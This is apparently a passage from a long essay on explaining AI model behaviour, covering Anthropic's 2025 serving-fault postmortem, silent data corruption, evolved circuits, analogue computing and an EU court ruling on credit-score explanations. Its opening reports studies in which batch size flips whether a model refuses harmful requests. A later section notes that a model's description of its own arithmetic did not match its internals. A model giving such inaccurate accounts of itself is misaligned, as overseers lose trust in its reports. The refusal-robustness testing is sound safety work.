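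Refusals make a clear test because the model either helps or it doesn't. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for prompts where changing the batch size changed whether the model refused. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested 63 cases, but after reading them Kadadekar accepted only 17, or about 0.16 per cent of the relevant answers. Most of the others were refusals in different words. Kadadekar also ran 55 prompts whose scores had changed before, including some ordinary questions. With the usual kernels 22 of them changed again, and with batch-invariant kernels none did. In a wider test of 15 models, changes from helping to refusing were about twice as common as the reverse, so there is no sign that batching generally makes models less safe. But for the few prompts where batching does change a refusal,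 the difference between refusing a harmful request and carrying it out is too important to dismiss as noise.

It is therefore reasonable to call these differences "noise" when discussing an average over many problems, or what the model represents before it picks a token, but wrong when discussing a single answer that changed. The word is also misleading if readers take it to mean that the differences are random. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same results for batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the kernels add numbers in only a few different orders and that each order always gives the same result.

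For the same reason, we can't treat the 992 and the 8 as the model's probabilities. A weighted random draw would have produced each of two nearly tied phrases about half the time. But the draw was off, so the proportions depended on how often the server used each order. With different traffic, the same model might have written "New York City" far more often.

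## The infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic did not start investigating until late August because the complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual mixed feedback. It found three separate faults in the systems that run the models and described them in September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company attributed the problems to its infrastructure alone. These faults differ from rounding, which can change a model's answer even when the machines work as intended.

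### Three overlapping faults

The earliest fault began on 5 August and affected the model Sonnet 4. The software that distributes requests mistakenly sent some shorter ones to servers that Anthropic was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this happened to about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

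On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged in the text. An English answer might contain Chinese characters or the Thai word for "hello", and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

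The third fault, also from late August, was in the step that selects the most likely tokens. Anthropic confirmed it only in Haiku 3.5 but thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. The company did not say what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the routine load-balancing change. The developer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarked that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, which may be another reason the real problem took so long to recognise.

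### How the most likely token disappeared

Claude's software draws each token at random from the most likely candidates. It keeps only enough of the top tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The models are too big for one chip, so the software has to combine data from several chips to rank the tokens.

In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is, was zero. At that setting the software should pick the most likely token every time. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to number formats. The models calculated probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU works natively in FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates the engineers' code into the chip's instructions, therefore converted some operations to FP32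 to make them faster. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most likely token used slightly different numbers.

As a simplified example of how a token can vanish this way, suppose one step computes the highest probability as 0.4010 in FP32. Another step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it reads the probabilities in BF16, which rounds 0.4010 to about 0.4004. Because 0.4004 is below 0.4010, the software discards the most likely token.

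On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatched formats, which had caused the failures of 2024. The engineers believed they had dealt with the cause, so they removed the workaround. This exposed a different fault, which the workaround had happened to hide and which caused the failures of August 2025. To save time, the software found the top candidates by an approximate method. This method may make mistakes about the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. But a compiler error sometimes made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and drop the most likely token.

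The engineers had trouble diagnosing this fault because its behavior changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. They eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the error but gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that were consistent with the fault. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too. They also switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens after finding that it was no longer much slower.

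### Three kinds of transparency

Suppose a user had asked why Claude wrote a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. The weights explain why the model could write Thai, but servers without the fault had the same weights. The difference was in the configuration, which someone who studied only the weights would not have found.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that people may want to know about a program:

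- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data it actually used.

Creel illustrates the need for run transparency with a telescope carried by a balloon. At high altitude, cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescope's electronics and corrupt its data. Scientists who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly could still miss this, because they would also need to know about the hardware and the stored data in that run.

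Anthropic's engineers were in a similar position with the compiler fault. They knew the algorithm and could read their own code, but they still needed to find out what happened when XLA compiled that code and a TPU ran it with a certain batch size. Creel explicitly includes problems that arise when a program becomes machine code under run transparency. The division is not exact, since XLA is itself a program and the error is a mistake in its code, but the engineers learned of that mistake only because particular runs went wrong. Explaining the Thai characters and the misrouted requests also requires run transparency, because we need to know which server handled a request and how Anthropic had configured that server.

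An execution trace would supply much of this knowledge, though it might not be enough for a misrouted request. The server may have carried out its own instructions perfectly, in which case no step in the trace would be wrong and the only mistake was that the request had gone there. (Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short prompts.)

Creel also denies that tracing every step makes a program transparent. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had suggested that an opaque computation would become transparent if we slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel objects that examining every step could take longer than a lifetime and would cover only one input, as others have objected to traces in general. Creel holds that we can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without the others, so someone could know exactly how a run went wrong without knowing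 the procedure the network had learned.

### Chips that miscalculate

Anthropic traced its faults to software and configuration, not to broken chips. In other cases the hardware is at fault. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that some processor cores in large fleets of servers occasionally miscalculate, although they passed the manufacturer's tests. The paper calls these cores "mercurial". Often the only symptom is a wrong result. A defect may affect only one component of a processor, so a small change to the code can make errors much more or less frequent. Such cores are extremely rare, but an operator with enough servers will have some.

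Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured how such corruption affects language models. They note that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy machine that trained the same model on the same data. The compiler, again XLA, fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines always produced identical numbers and any difference had to come from faulty hardware.

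When Ma and colleagues compared results within each layer, three of the faulty machines made no errors, while the worst got about 2.9 per cent of the numbers wrong in one type of calculation. Some wrong numbers were more than a hundred times too large, but the error in the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, never exceeded 5.1 per cent of their overall size.

Engineers usually monitor training through the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights gradually drifted apart. They drifted at about the same speed on most of the faulty machines, however often those machines made errors. Ma and colleagues infer that an error pushes training onto a slightly different path, and that how far the paths diverge depends more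 on the shape of the training problem than on the error.

They also trained an existing model further on sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, the model trained on a healthy machine scored 90.8 per cent. Nearly all the models trained on faulty machines scored about the same, but one scored zero. Its loss had jumped near the end of training. On other machines, similar jumps halfway through did no lasting harm because training had time to recover. Guessing would have scored well above zero, so the damaged model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

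If that model later ran on a working chip, a trace of its answer would contain no miscalculation, because the fault that corrupted the weights happened during training, on a different machine. Only a trace of the training run would contain the fault, and that trace would be far longer.

Researchers seldom get access to faulty machines. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulates the faults instead and reports that their effect depends on which bit, kernel and stage of the computation they hit. *TrainSDC* (2026) examines whether a wrong value fades or persists through later updates. It also presents a protection method that kept training on course when faults were frequent enough to make unprotected training fail.

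### What makes a step a fault

Anthropic's engineers linked symptoms to recent changes, reversed the changes, and reduced the compiler error to a program short enough to check against the right answer. Ma and colleagues compared the results of selected calculations. Both groups were looking for a place where the machine had not done what it should, and neither found the faults by reading a complete trace.

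A physical record does not specify what the machine should do. The voltages in a defective chip obey the laws of physics just as those in a good one do, so nothing has gone wrong at the physical level. We can call a step an error only if we have a description of what the machine is supposed to do, such as "multiply these numbers" or "return the most likely tokens", and both of these are at a higher level than the voltages.

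The mismatched number formats show how much depends on that account. Anthropic's engineers first treated the dropped token as the result of a bug. They later learned that the conversion to FP32 was "expected behavior" for a compiler setting that allows extra precision and is on by default. The conversion followed the compiler's rules even though it was wrong for Anthropic's purposes. Similarly, the approximate method was allowed to get unlikely tokens wrong, so its errors counted as faults only when they involved tokens that mattered.

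Engineers still need a specification when they can compare two machines, though a defender of the physical story could object that the comparison is enough. It shows where the machines differ, but to decide which one is faulty, someone needs to know what the result should have been. Ma and colleagues made such a comparison, and Creel describes a similar case in cosmology, in which scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages and uncovered errors that the field had not known about. In the case Ma and colleagues studied, the cloud provider had identified the bad machines partly by comparing their results with answers worked out in advance.

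Engineers still need the low-level explanation, because the specification "return the most likely tokens" doesn't explain why the most likely token went missing. But they can use the specification to ignore almost everything in the trace and concentrate on the step that departs from what was specified. That step explains the output, whereas a description of what the network represents would not.

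Recording a run in detail can also change it. One of the faulty machines made errors only rarely over 4,000 training steps while Ma and colleagues were checking every part of every layer. When they checked only once per step, they found errors in the gradients at every step. They think the extra checks kept the chips less busy, which made faults less likely. Anthropic's compiler fault also changed when debugging tools were on. This interference limits what engineers can learn from the traces they can make, but it is not an objection to traces in principle, because an ideal recorder would not interfere.

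### Similar complaints in 2026

In spring 2026 users again reported that Claude had got worse, and the problem again looked broad and inconsistent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes in Claude Code and related products, not to the systems that run the models. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April.

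The bug made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, but the model was responding normally to a conversation from which its own reasoning was missing. A trace would have recorded correct arithmetic throughout. To explain the forgetfulness, we need to know what text the model received and what the software had removed from it. Users could not have told from the symptoms alone that the servers were at fault in 2025 but not in this case.

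Other incidents in 2026 are less clear. According to *AI API security* (2026), a blog post by cside, which sells browser-security software, some Claude users on 5 June received what looked like answers to other people's prompts. Anthropic had recorded "elevated errors" but, when cside wrote, had not confirmed that answers had gone to the wrong users. A Gemini user made a similar, unconfirmed complaint on Google's developer forum, in *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, and mentioned having "no visibility into the serving infrastructure". If these users were right, the models may have given good answers to other people's questions. On 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into one of the company's models, at first without giving a cause.

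### Whether a fault explains the model's behaviour

Someone who prefers higher-level explanations can accept all of this and reply that a fault explains a malfunction, not the model's behaviour. A flat tyre explains why a car stopped but not how its engine works. This reply is convincing for the compiler fault. The model had already returned its probabilities when the software that chooses a token lost the best candidate, so researchers who want to know how Claude represents language can ignore the episode.

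The reply is less convincing when applied to a whole answer. Once a stray Thai word is in the text, whether Claude returns to English depends largely on its weights, and recovering from such mistakes is part of its behaviour. To explain the whole answer, we need the configuration to explain the stray word and the model to explain what came after it.

Corrupted training is even harder to dismiss as a malfunction. The model that scored zero was clearly broken, but its damaged weights were all there was to study. Most of the other faulty machines produced models with different weights that scored about as well as the healthy one. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more often than if Ma and colleagues had only shuffled the training questions. For some questions, silent errors during training partly explain why such a model gives one answer rather than another, even though nobody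 would call either answer a malfunction.

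## Circuits and networks that rely on the peculiarities of their hardware

A hardware fault can make a good model fail, but some systems work only because of physical details that the chip's designers expected everyone to ignore. An explanation that leaves out those details will probably miss what makes the system work, so these cases should favour a physical explanation.

### A circuit evolved on one chip

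Engineers normally design a circuit by reasoning about its parts. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit designed by artificial evolution, in which software makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic gates and connections software can rearrange. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid of cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell in that corner computed and which neighbours it exchanged signals with.

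The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would make this easy, but Thompson provided no clock or other timing component. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure intervals roughly 100,000 times longer than that.

The first generation was 50 random strings. Software loaded each string onto the chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged to the next generation. Software produced the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. The run took two to three weeks.

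No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 2,800 only brief glitches remained, and the last spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. During evolution, the output took on shapes that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally sits at one of two voltages. Designers follow rules that keep it there, but the evolved circuits didn't have to follow those rules and could use anything the transistors did.

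To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs at constant values, a few more at a time, and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet holding one of them constant made the circuit work much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

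The circuit worked across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, so it depended on its particular piece of silicon but still mostly worked in the new position. A different circuit from the final population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

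### How far the later analysis got

Thompson and Layzell later studied the circuit and confirmed that it also worked less well on another chip of the same model. They drew the necessary cells as an ordinary logic diagram with three parts, each containing feedback loops. When the input goes high, the loops in the first two parts stop within 20 billionths of a second, and the third part holds the output steady. The circuit then does nothing until the input goes low again. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after that, the output correctly indicates whether the pulse that just ended lasted 50 or 500 millionths of a second.

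This was so surprising that they checked it by measuring the power consumption, bringing internal signals out to a pin, and building a detector for pulses too short to see otherwise. They found no activity during the pulse. Something in the chip must store how long the pulse lasted, but it is not the logic value of any gate. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away in some unintended capacitance, but they could not confirm this. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour.

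They understood the rest much better. When the pulse ends, the first part begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two parts convert the difference into a steady output. A simulation of this stage worked. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside the path signals take from the first part to the others. Changing the delays on that path in the simulation had a similar effect to disturbing the cells, so the cells probably matter because they fine-tune the timing.

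Thompson and Layzell also examined the first ancestor that responded to the tones. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The two circuits differed only in ways that should not matter, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. The logic gates alone therefore can't explain why one circuit worked and the other did not.

A trace that recorded every gate as 0 or 1 would have the same problem, however complete it was. A record of the voltages might contain the answer, provided it included a capacitance nobody knew was there. This case therefore supports those who favor a physical explanation. But the description "a short pulse sends the output high and a long one sends it low" is also correct, and it predicts what the circuit will do within the right range of temperatures. The logic diagram, at the level between the physical and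 behavioral descriptions, fails even though both of them are correct.

### A linear network that gained from depth

A layer of a neural network that only multiplies by weights and adds is linear. If we leave aside added constants, doubling its input doubles its output. Stacking such layers should achieve nothing, because

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

so a single layer with the combined weights W₂W₁ would do the same job. For this reason, networks normally apply a function such as max(0, n) between layers. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that had no such function and gained from depth anyway, because a computer's arithmetic is not exactly linear.

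The network used the 32-bit format FP32, in which the smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The next number up is only about one part in 8 million larger, but the gap between 2⁻¹²⁶ and zero is much wider. Computers can fill this gap with less precise numbers called denormals. TensorFlow, the software OpenAI used, switched denormals off for everything except matrix multiplication, so the result of any other operation became zero if it fell in the gap, which programmers call underflow.

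OpenAI's network divides the numbers from its first layer by 2¹²⁵, which turns 1 into twice the smallest ordinary number. Anything between −0.5 and 0.5 then falls in the gap:

0.4 ÷ 2¹²⁵ becomes 0
0.8 ÷ 2¹²⁵ stays 0.8 ÷ 2¹²⁵

Doubling the input has changed the output from zero to a nonzero value, which a linear function cannot do. The number format acts as the missing nonlinear function between the layers by replacing small values with zero and keeping the rest. At the end, the network multiplies by 2¹²⁵ to bring the numbers back to a normal size.

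The usual training method could not discover this, because it works out how to adjust the weights from formulas that treat the network as linear. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and measure the results. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the same network did much better:

| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
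|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with very small numbers | over 99% | 96.7% |

In this case and Thompson's, a search guided only by results found an effect that the standard description leaves out. Thompson's circuit relies on the physics of a particular piece of silicon, while the digit network relies on a rule that sets very small numbers to zero. Any chip that follows the rule will produce the same zeros, whatever its voltages, although a different order of additions could still change some results slightly. A chip of the same design with denormals switched on would represent those small numbers, and the network should lose most of its advantage.

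An arithmetic trace would therefore explain the digit network's success, or at least show where the zeros appear. Someone who had the weights and used textbook algebra would wrongly conclude that the network was linear, but they could correct the algebra without learning anything about transistors.

### Weights that are useful on only one device

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested deliberately building networks that depend on their particular hardware. The learned weights of such a network "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Hinton called this mortal computation, because what the device has learned is lost when the device fails. An ordinary digital model is immortal in this sense, because its weights also work on other copies of the hardware.

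*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) argues that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing to achieve this immortality. Analogue devices, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages, could use far less power. They would need a learning method that can exploit a device's quirks without an accurate model of them.

One common design is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. Each weight is a conductance G, a measure of how easily current flows, and each input is a voltage V. The current through a resistor is V × G, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so the current on wire j is

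I_j = V₁G₁j + V₂G₂j + …

A digital chip calculates this sum of products in billions of separate steps, while the analog circuit produces it all at once. But no two resistors are quite alike, and setting them is imprecise, as *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains. The weights in the device differ from the intended ones and may drift, so each device needs at least some training of its own and perhaps repeated retraining.

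Jin and Chaffey (2026), in *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, measured the effect in simulations of a small analogue circuit that identifies the species of an iris from four measurements of the flower. They trained weights in software and copied them into circuits whose transistors differed at random. With the variation that the manufacturer's data predict, the circuits identified 93.3 per cent of the test flowers correctly. With almost four times as much variation, as in smaller transistors, the median fell to 76.7 per cent and the worst circuit's accuracy was 53 per cent. They then trained the weights further on each of the four worst circuits, which raised accuracy from 53–63 per cent to 88–96 per cent. These percentages are rough because there were only 30 test flowers, but the improvement is too large to be chance.

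Some analogue hardware is less sensitive than this. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports tests of five copies of an analogue chip on 4,078 samples, ten times each. The results varied slightly from chip to chip, and repeated runs on one chip had a standard deviation of less than 0.14 per cent.

Other devices do not imitate digital arithmetic. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hardware that copies a digital network operation by operation from hardware whose own physical behaviour training adjusts. For some systems in the second group, we have no list of multiplications to trace. Researchers can train a digital twin, a software model of the device, but *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) points out that each device needs its own twin, which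 goes out of date as the hardware drifts. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) suggests making manufacturing flaws, noise and drift part of what a light-based network learns, instead of only correcting for them later.

All of these systems are still far smaller than a commercial language model. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the largest programmable grids hold about a million weights each, and that a chip holds fewer than 100 million in total. The largest models have around a trillion. Ulmann and colleagues describe an analogue design for attention that handles text about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. *Physical Foundation Models* proposes much larger systems, such as a block of glass with a trillion fixed weights that computes as light passes through it. The paper gives rough calculations for this but no working device.

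### When a model comes apart from its chip

We can explain a digital model apart from its chip if two things are true. The digital description has to be complete enough to determine its own next step, so that physical states that count as the same digital state always lead to the same digital result. With the inputs held fixed, we can write this as

R(P(s)) = D(R(s))

Here s is the physical state of the chip, P is what physics does to it, R reads a physical state as bits, and D is the digital rule. This condition has the same form as the test for causal abstraction. The model must also use only operations that another machine can carry out. Kleiner uses this second requirement to define an immortal computation as one that consists entirely of operations from a fixed set. For a digital chip, that set is the instructions its designers guarantee.

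Thompson's circuit fails the first requirement. Suppose the output is low when either a short or a long pulse arrives. At the end of the pulse, every gate has the same logic value in both cases, but the output then goes high after the short pulse and stays low after the long one. No digital rule D can give two different results for the same digital state. The digit network meets both requirements once its rules include underflow.

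Thompson's circuit relied on the peculiarities of its chip even though the chip was digital, whereas the five copies of the analogue chip were similar enough to give nearly the same classifications. A model can also be fixed permanently in hardware without relying on that hardware's peculiarities. According to Wright and colleagues, the company Taalas has built the language model Llama 3.1 8B into a digital chip that can run nothing else, yet the same weights still run on ordinary processors.

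When both requirements hold, the particular voltages make no difference to the later steps, because any others that count as the same bits would have led to the same steps. That is a good reason to leave them out of an explanation, even for someone who thinks only physical events produce anything.

The physical intuition does much better where the requirements fail. We can't tell from a list of weights how one of Jin and Chaffey's mismatched circuits classifies a flower, because we also need to know how its transistors differ. Even so, we may need very little of the physical record. *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks* (Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of self-adjusting resistors, built and trained alternately on two tasks it should have been able to learn together. The network cycled instead of settling, partly forgetting each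 task while it learned the other, which a perfect version would not do.

The cause was a small constant error in how each resistor adjusted itself. When many settings solve the current task equally well, nothing corrects the error, so the network drifts among them and away from the settings that suit the other task. Dillavou's group added one number per resistor, based on measured errors, to the equations for a smaller network, and closely predicted how badly it performed and how far its settings moved in each cycle. This explanation is physical but very different from a trace, and it applies to any network of this kind whose parts have such errors.

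It is less clear whether mortal computation makes a system impossible to describe digitally. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. On the weaker one, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that outsiders do not fully know. On the stronger one, it relies on properties of the hardware that no ordinary digital computation has. Jin and Chaffey's results fit the weaker reading, because their mismatched circuits, quirks included, existed only as digital simulations. Ulmann and colleagues also report that digital machines can compute anything analogue ones can, if the result has to survive small disturbances. Thompson's circuit is a better candidate for the stronger reading, because nobody managed to simulate all of it. But Thompson and Layzell guessed that the missing piece was an unmeasured capacitance, which a simulation could include once somebody measured it.

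## A refused phone contract, and what counts as an explanation to a person

Engineers can choose whichever account of a model suits their purpose, but a person rejected by an automated system usually has to rely on what the company tells them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what kind of explanation she could demand.

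### A good rating and a refusal

The credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria made the assessment of the customer, whom the court calls CK. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, chiefly those that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects.

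Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. In October 2019 a federal court decided that this was not enough for CK to understand the score. The company still told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, nevertheless considered the company's duty fulfilled, so CK took the city to court.

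What the company had told CK also appeared to be wrong, because it showed her as having very good credit even though the actual assessment had led to her refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. For a short formula, this information is close to an execution trace, and CK could have used it to recalculate her score. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court thought nobody could verify the company's account with less than this, and it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

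### Neither the formula nor every step

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company had to give it in a concise and intelligible form, so neither a complex formula nor a "detailed description of all the steps" would be enough. The judges reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest such decisions unless they understand why the decision went against them.

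The judges added that a complicated method does not excuse a company from explaining it. They suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation answers a what-if question, as Woodward's account of explanation requires. They also said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the result it had given CK.

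The judges decided that a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. They also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The ruling is strong evidence that a trace is the wrong thing to send to a customer, but weaker evidence that a trace explains nothing. The judges objected that a list of steps is not concise and intelligible enough, so it may still be an explanation of some other kind. A list of steps might also have been more useful than a summary for checking whether the company had told CK the truth. An expert who recalculates a score from the real data and formula can discover that the official explanation is false, even if CK could not understand the calculation.

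### Models that nobody can summarise

A credit formula with a few factors is easy to put into words, but a large neural network may not be. A company that uses such a network can still follow the judges' suggestion by changing a customer's data and running the network again. The company would learn which changes reverse the decision, but not how the network works.

Many different changes might have changed the result, however, and somebody has to choose which to report. Suppose a company accepts anyone who scores at least 50, and a woman scores 44. She would have scored 52 with a different address, and 51 if she were a man. If the company mentions only her address, it tells her the truth but leaves out what may be her best reason to complain. The expert in CK's case listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data that went into the score. The judges did not specify which variations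 a company must report.

It is also unclear whether a few what-if answers would describe the principles "actually applied" by a network. They show what the network does with similar customers, but several procedures could give the same answers. Asking the model to explain itself may not help either, because a fluent explanation can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds did not match what researchers found inside it, and a lender's model could misdescribe its decision in the same way. The judges did not say how accurate a simplified explanation has to be. Since they ruled out complexity as an excuse, a company that can't produce an adequate explanation may have to stop using the model for decisions like this, though the judges did not say so.

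The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a related right in Article 86. When an organisation bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person affected can ask it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's credit. The organisation using the system, which in a case like CK's would be the phone company, must give the explanation, and this duty can apply even if a person made the final decision. Article 86 does not specify how to explain a model that nobody understands. It applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so the date may have changed.

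### Whether an explanation has to be understood

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that people who call neural networks unexplainable confuse explanation with understanding. They examine four standard accounts of scientific explanation. In the oldest, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and facts. In the others, we explain it by citing statistical laws, causal processes and their interactions, or the parts of a mechanism and what they do. They argue that, under all four accounts, an explanation is still an explanation when it gets more complicated.

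The deductive case is the clearest. Suppose that a steel ball rolls across a table because somebody has brought a magnet near it. We can deduce the movement from a law L, that magnets attract iron and steel, and the facts E about the ball and the magnet. We could replace L with several more detailed laws, L₁ to Lₙ, which together imply it:

if L and E imply the movement, then L₁, …, Lₙ and E also imply it

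The second deduction is harder to follow but just as valid. Erasmus and colleagues say we can explain in the same way how a medical network classified a mammogram, by listing all its weights and connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the most probable class wins. We could then work out every step of the forward pass, so on their view a trace counts as an explanation. They say people usually want an interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

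Their best argument is that understanding something requires having an explanation of it and meeting some further condition that depends partly on the person. If so, a reader's failure to understand doesn't show that there was no explanation. A child who is given general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit and can't follow it has still received an explanation. The same text may become clear to that child ten years later, but it would be odd to say that it only then became an explanation.

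They also allow explanations at the level of circuits, but think we can normally stop at the network unless there is some sign that the result depends on lower-level mechanisms. This is a sensible rule. The changing replies about Richard Feynman and the evolved circuit that stored the length of a pulse in something other than its logic gates were both such signs.

Others hold pragmatic accounts, on which a good explanation has to suit the person asking. Bas van Fraassen, for example, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and what counts as an answer depends on the alternatives the asker has in mind and the kind of reason the asker considers relevant. CK presumably wanted to know why the phone company refused her when it accepted other people, and which facts about her made the difference. An engineer might ask why the score changed after a software update, and a regulator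 might ask why the system rejects more women than men. All three would get the same trace of CK's assessment, although they need different answers.

The best argument for the pragmatic side is that relevance seems to be part of what makes something an explanation, not just what makes it easier to read. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which someone explaining why salt dissolved adds that it was under a spell. They accept that the irrelevant claim makes the explanation worse, but say it is still an explanation as long as it includes the fact that all salt dissolves. By that standard, a company could add a million true but irrelevant statements to the one CK needed and still claim to have explained its decision. Erasmus and colleagues admit that some readers may find their view hard to accept. Many people who had to search through the million statements would probably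 agree with those readers.

On the pragmatic view, the explanation CK needs depends on the question she asks, but not on whether the answer satisfies her. Whether a different address would have changed the result is a fact about the scoring system. A supporter of the four traditional accounts can accept this too. Erasmus and colleagues say that we can choose whichever kind of explanation suits our aims, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call an unsuitable account a poor explanation or no explanation at all. A trace is better described as a poor explanation for CK, because it does answer the engineer's question.

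Other philosophers think an explanation can fail because it is too complex, whoever asks for it. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, points out that the four accounts omit a fifth, on which we explain things by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws let us do this for planets, projectiles and tides. On this account, adding premises does make something less explanatory, and a network's weights are a huge number of premises. This resembles the idea that explaining is a kind of compression, and it gives us a reason to look for simplicity however much a human reader can take in.

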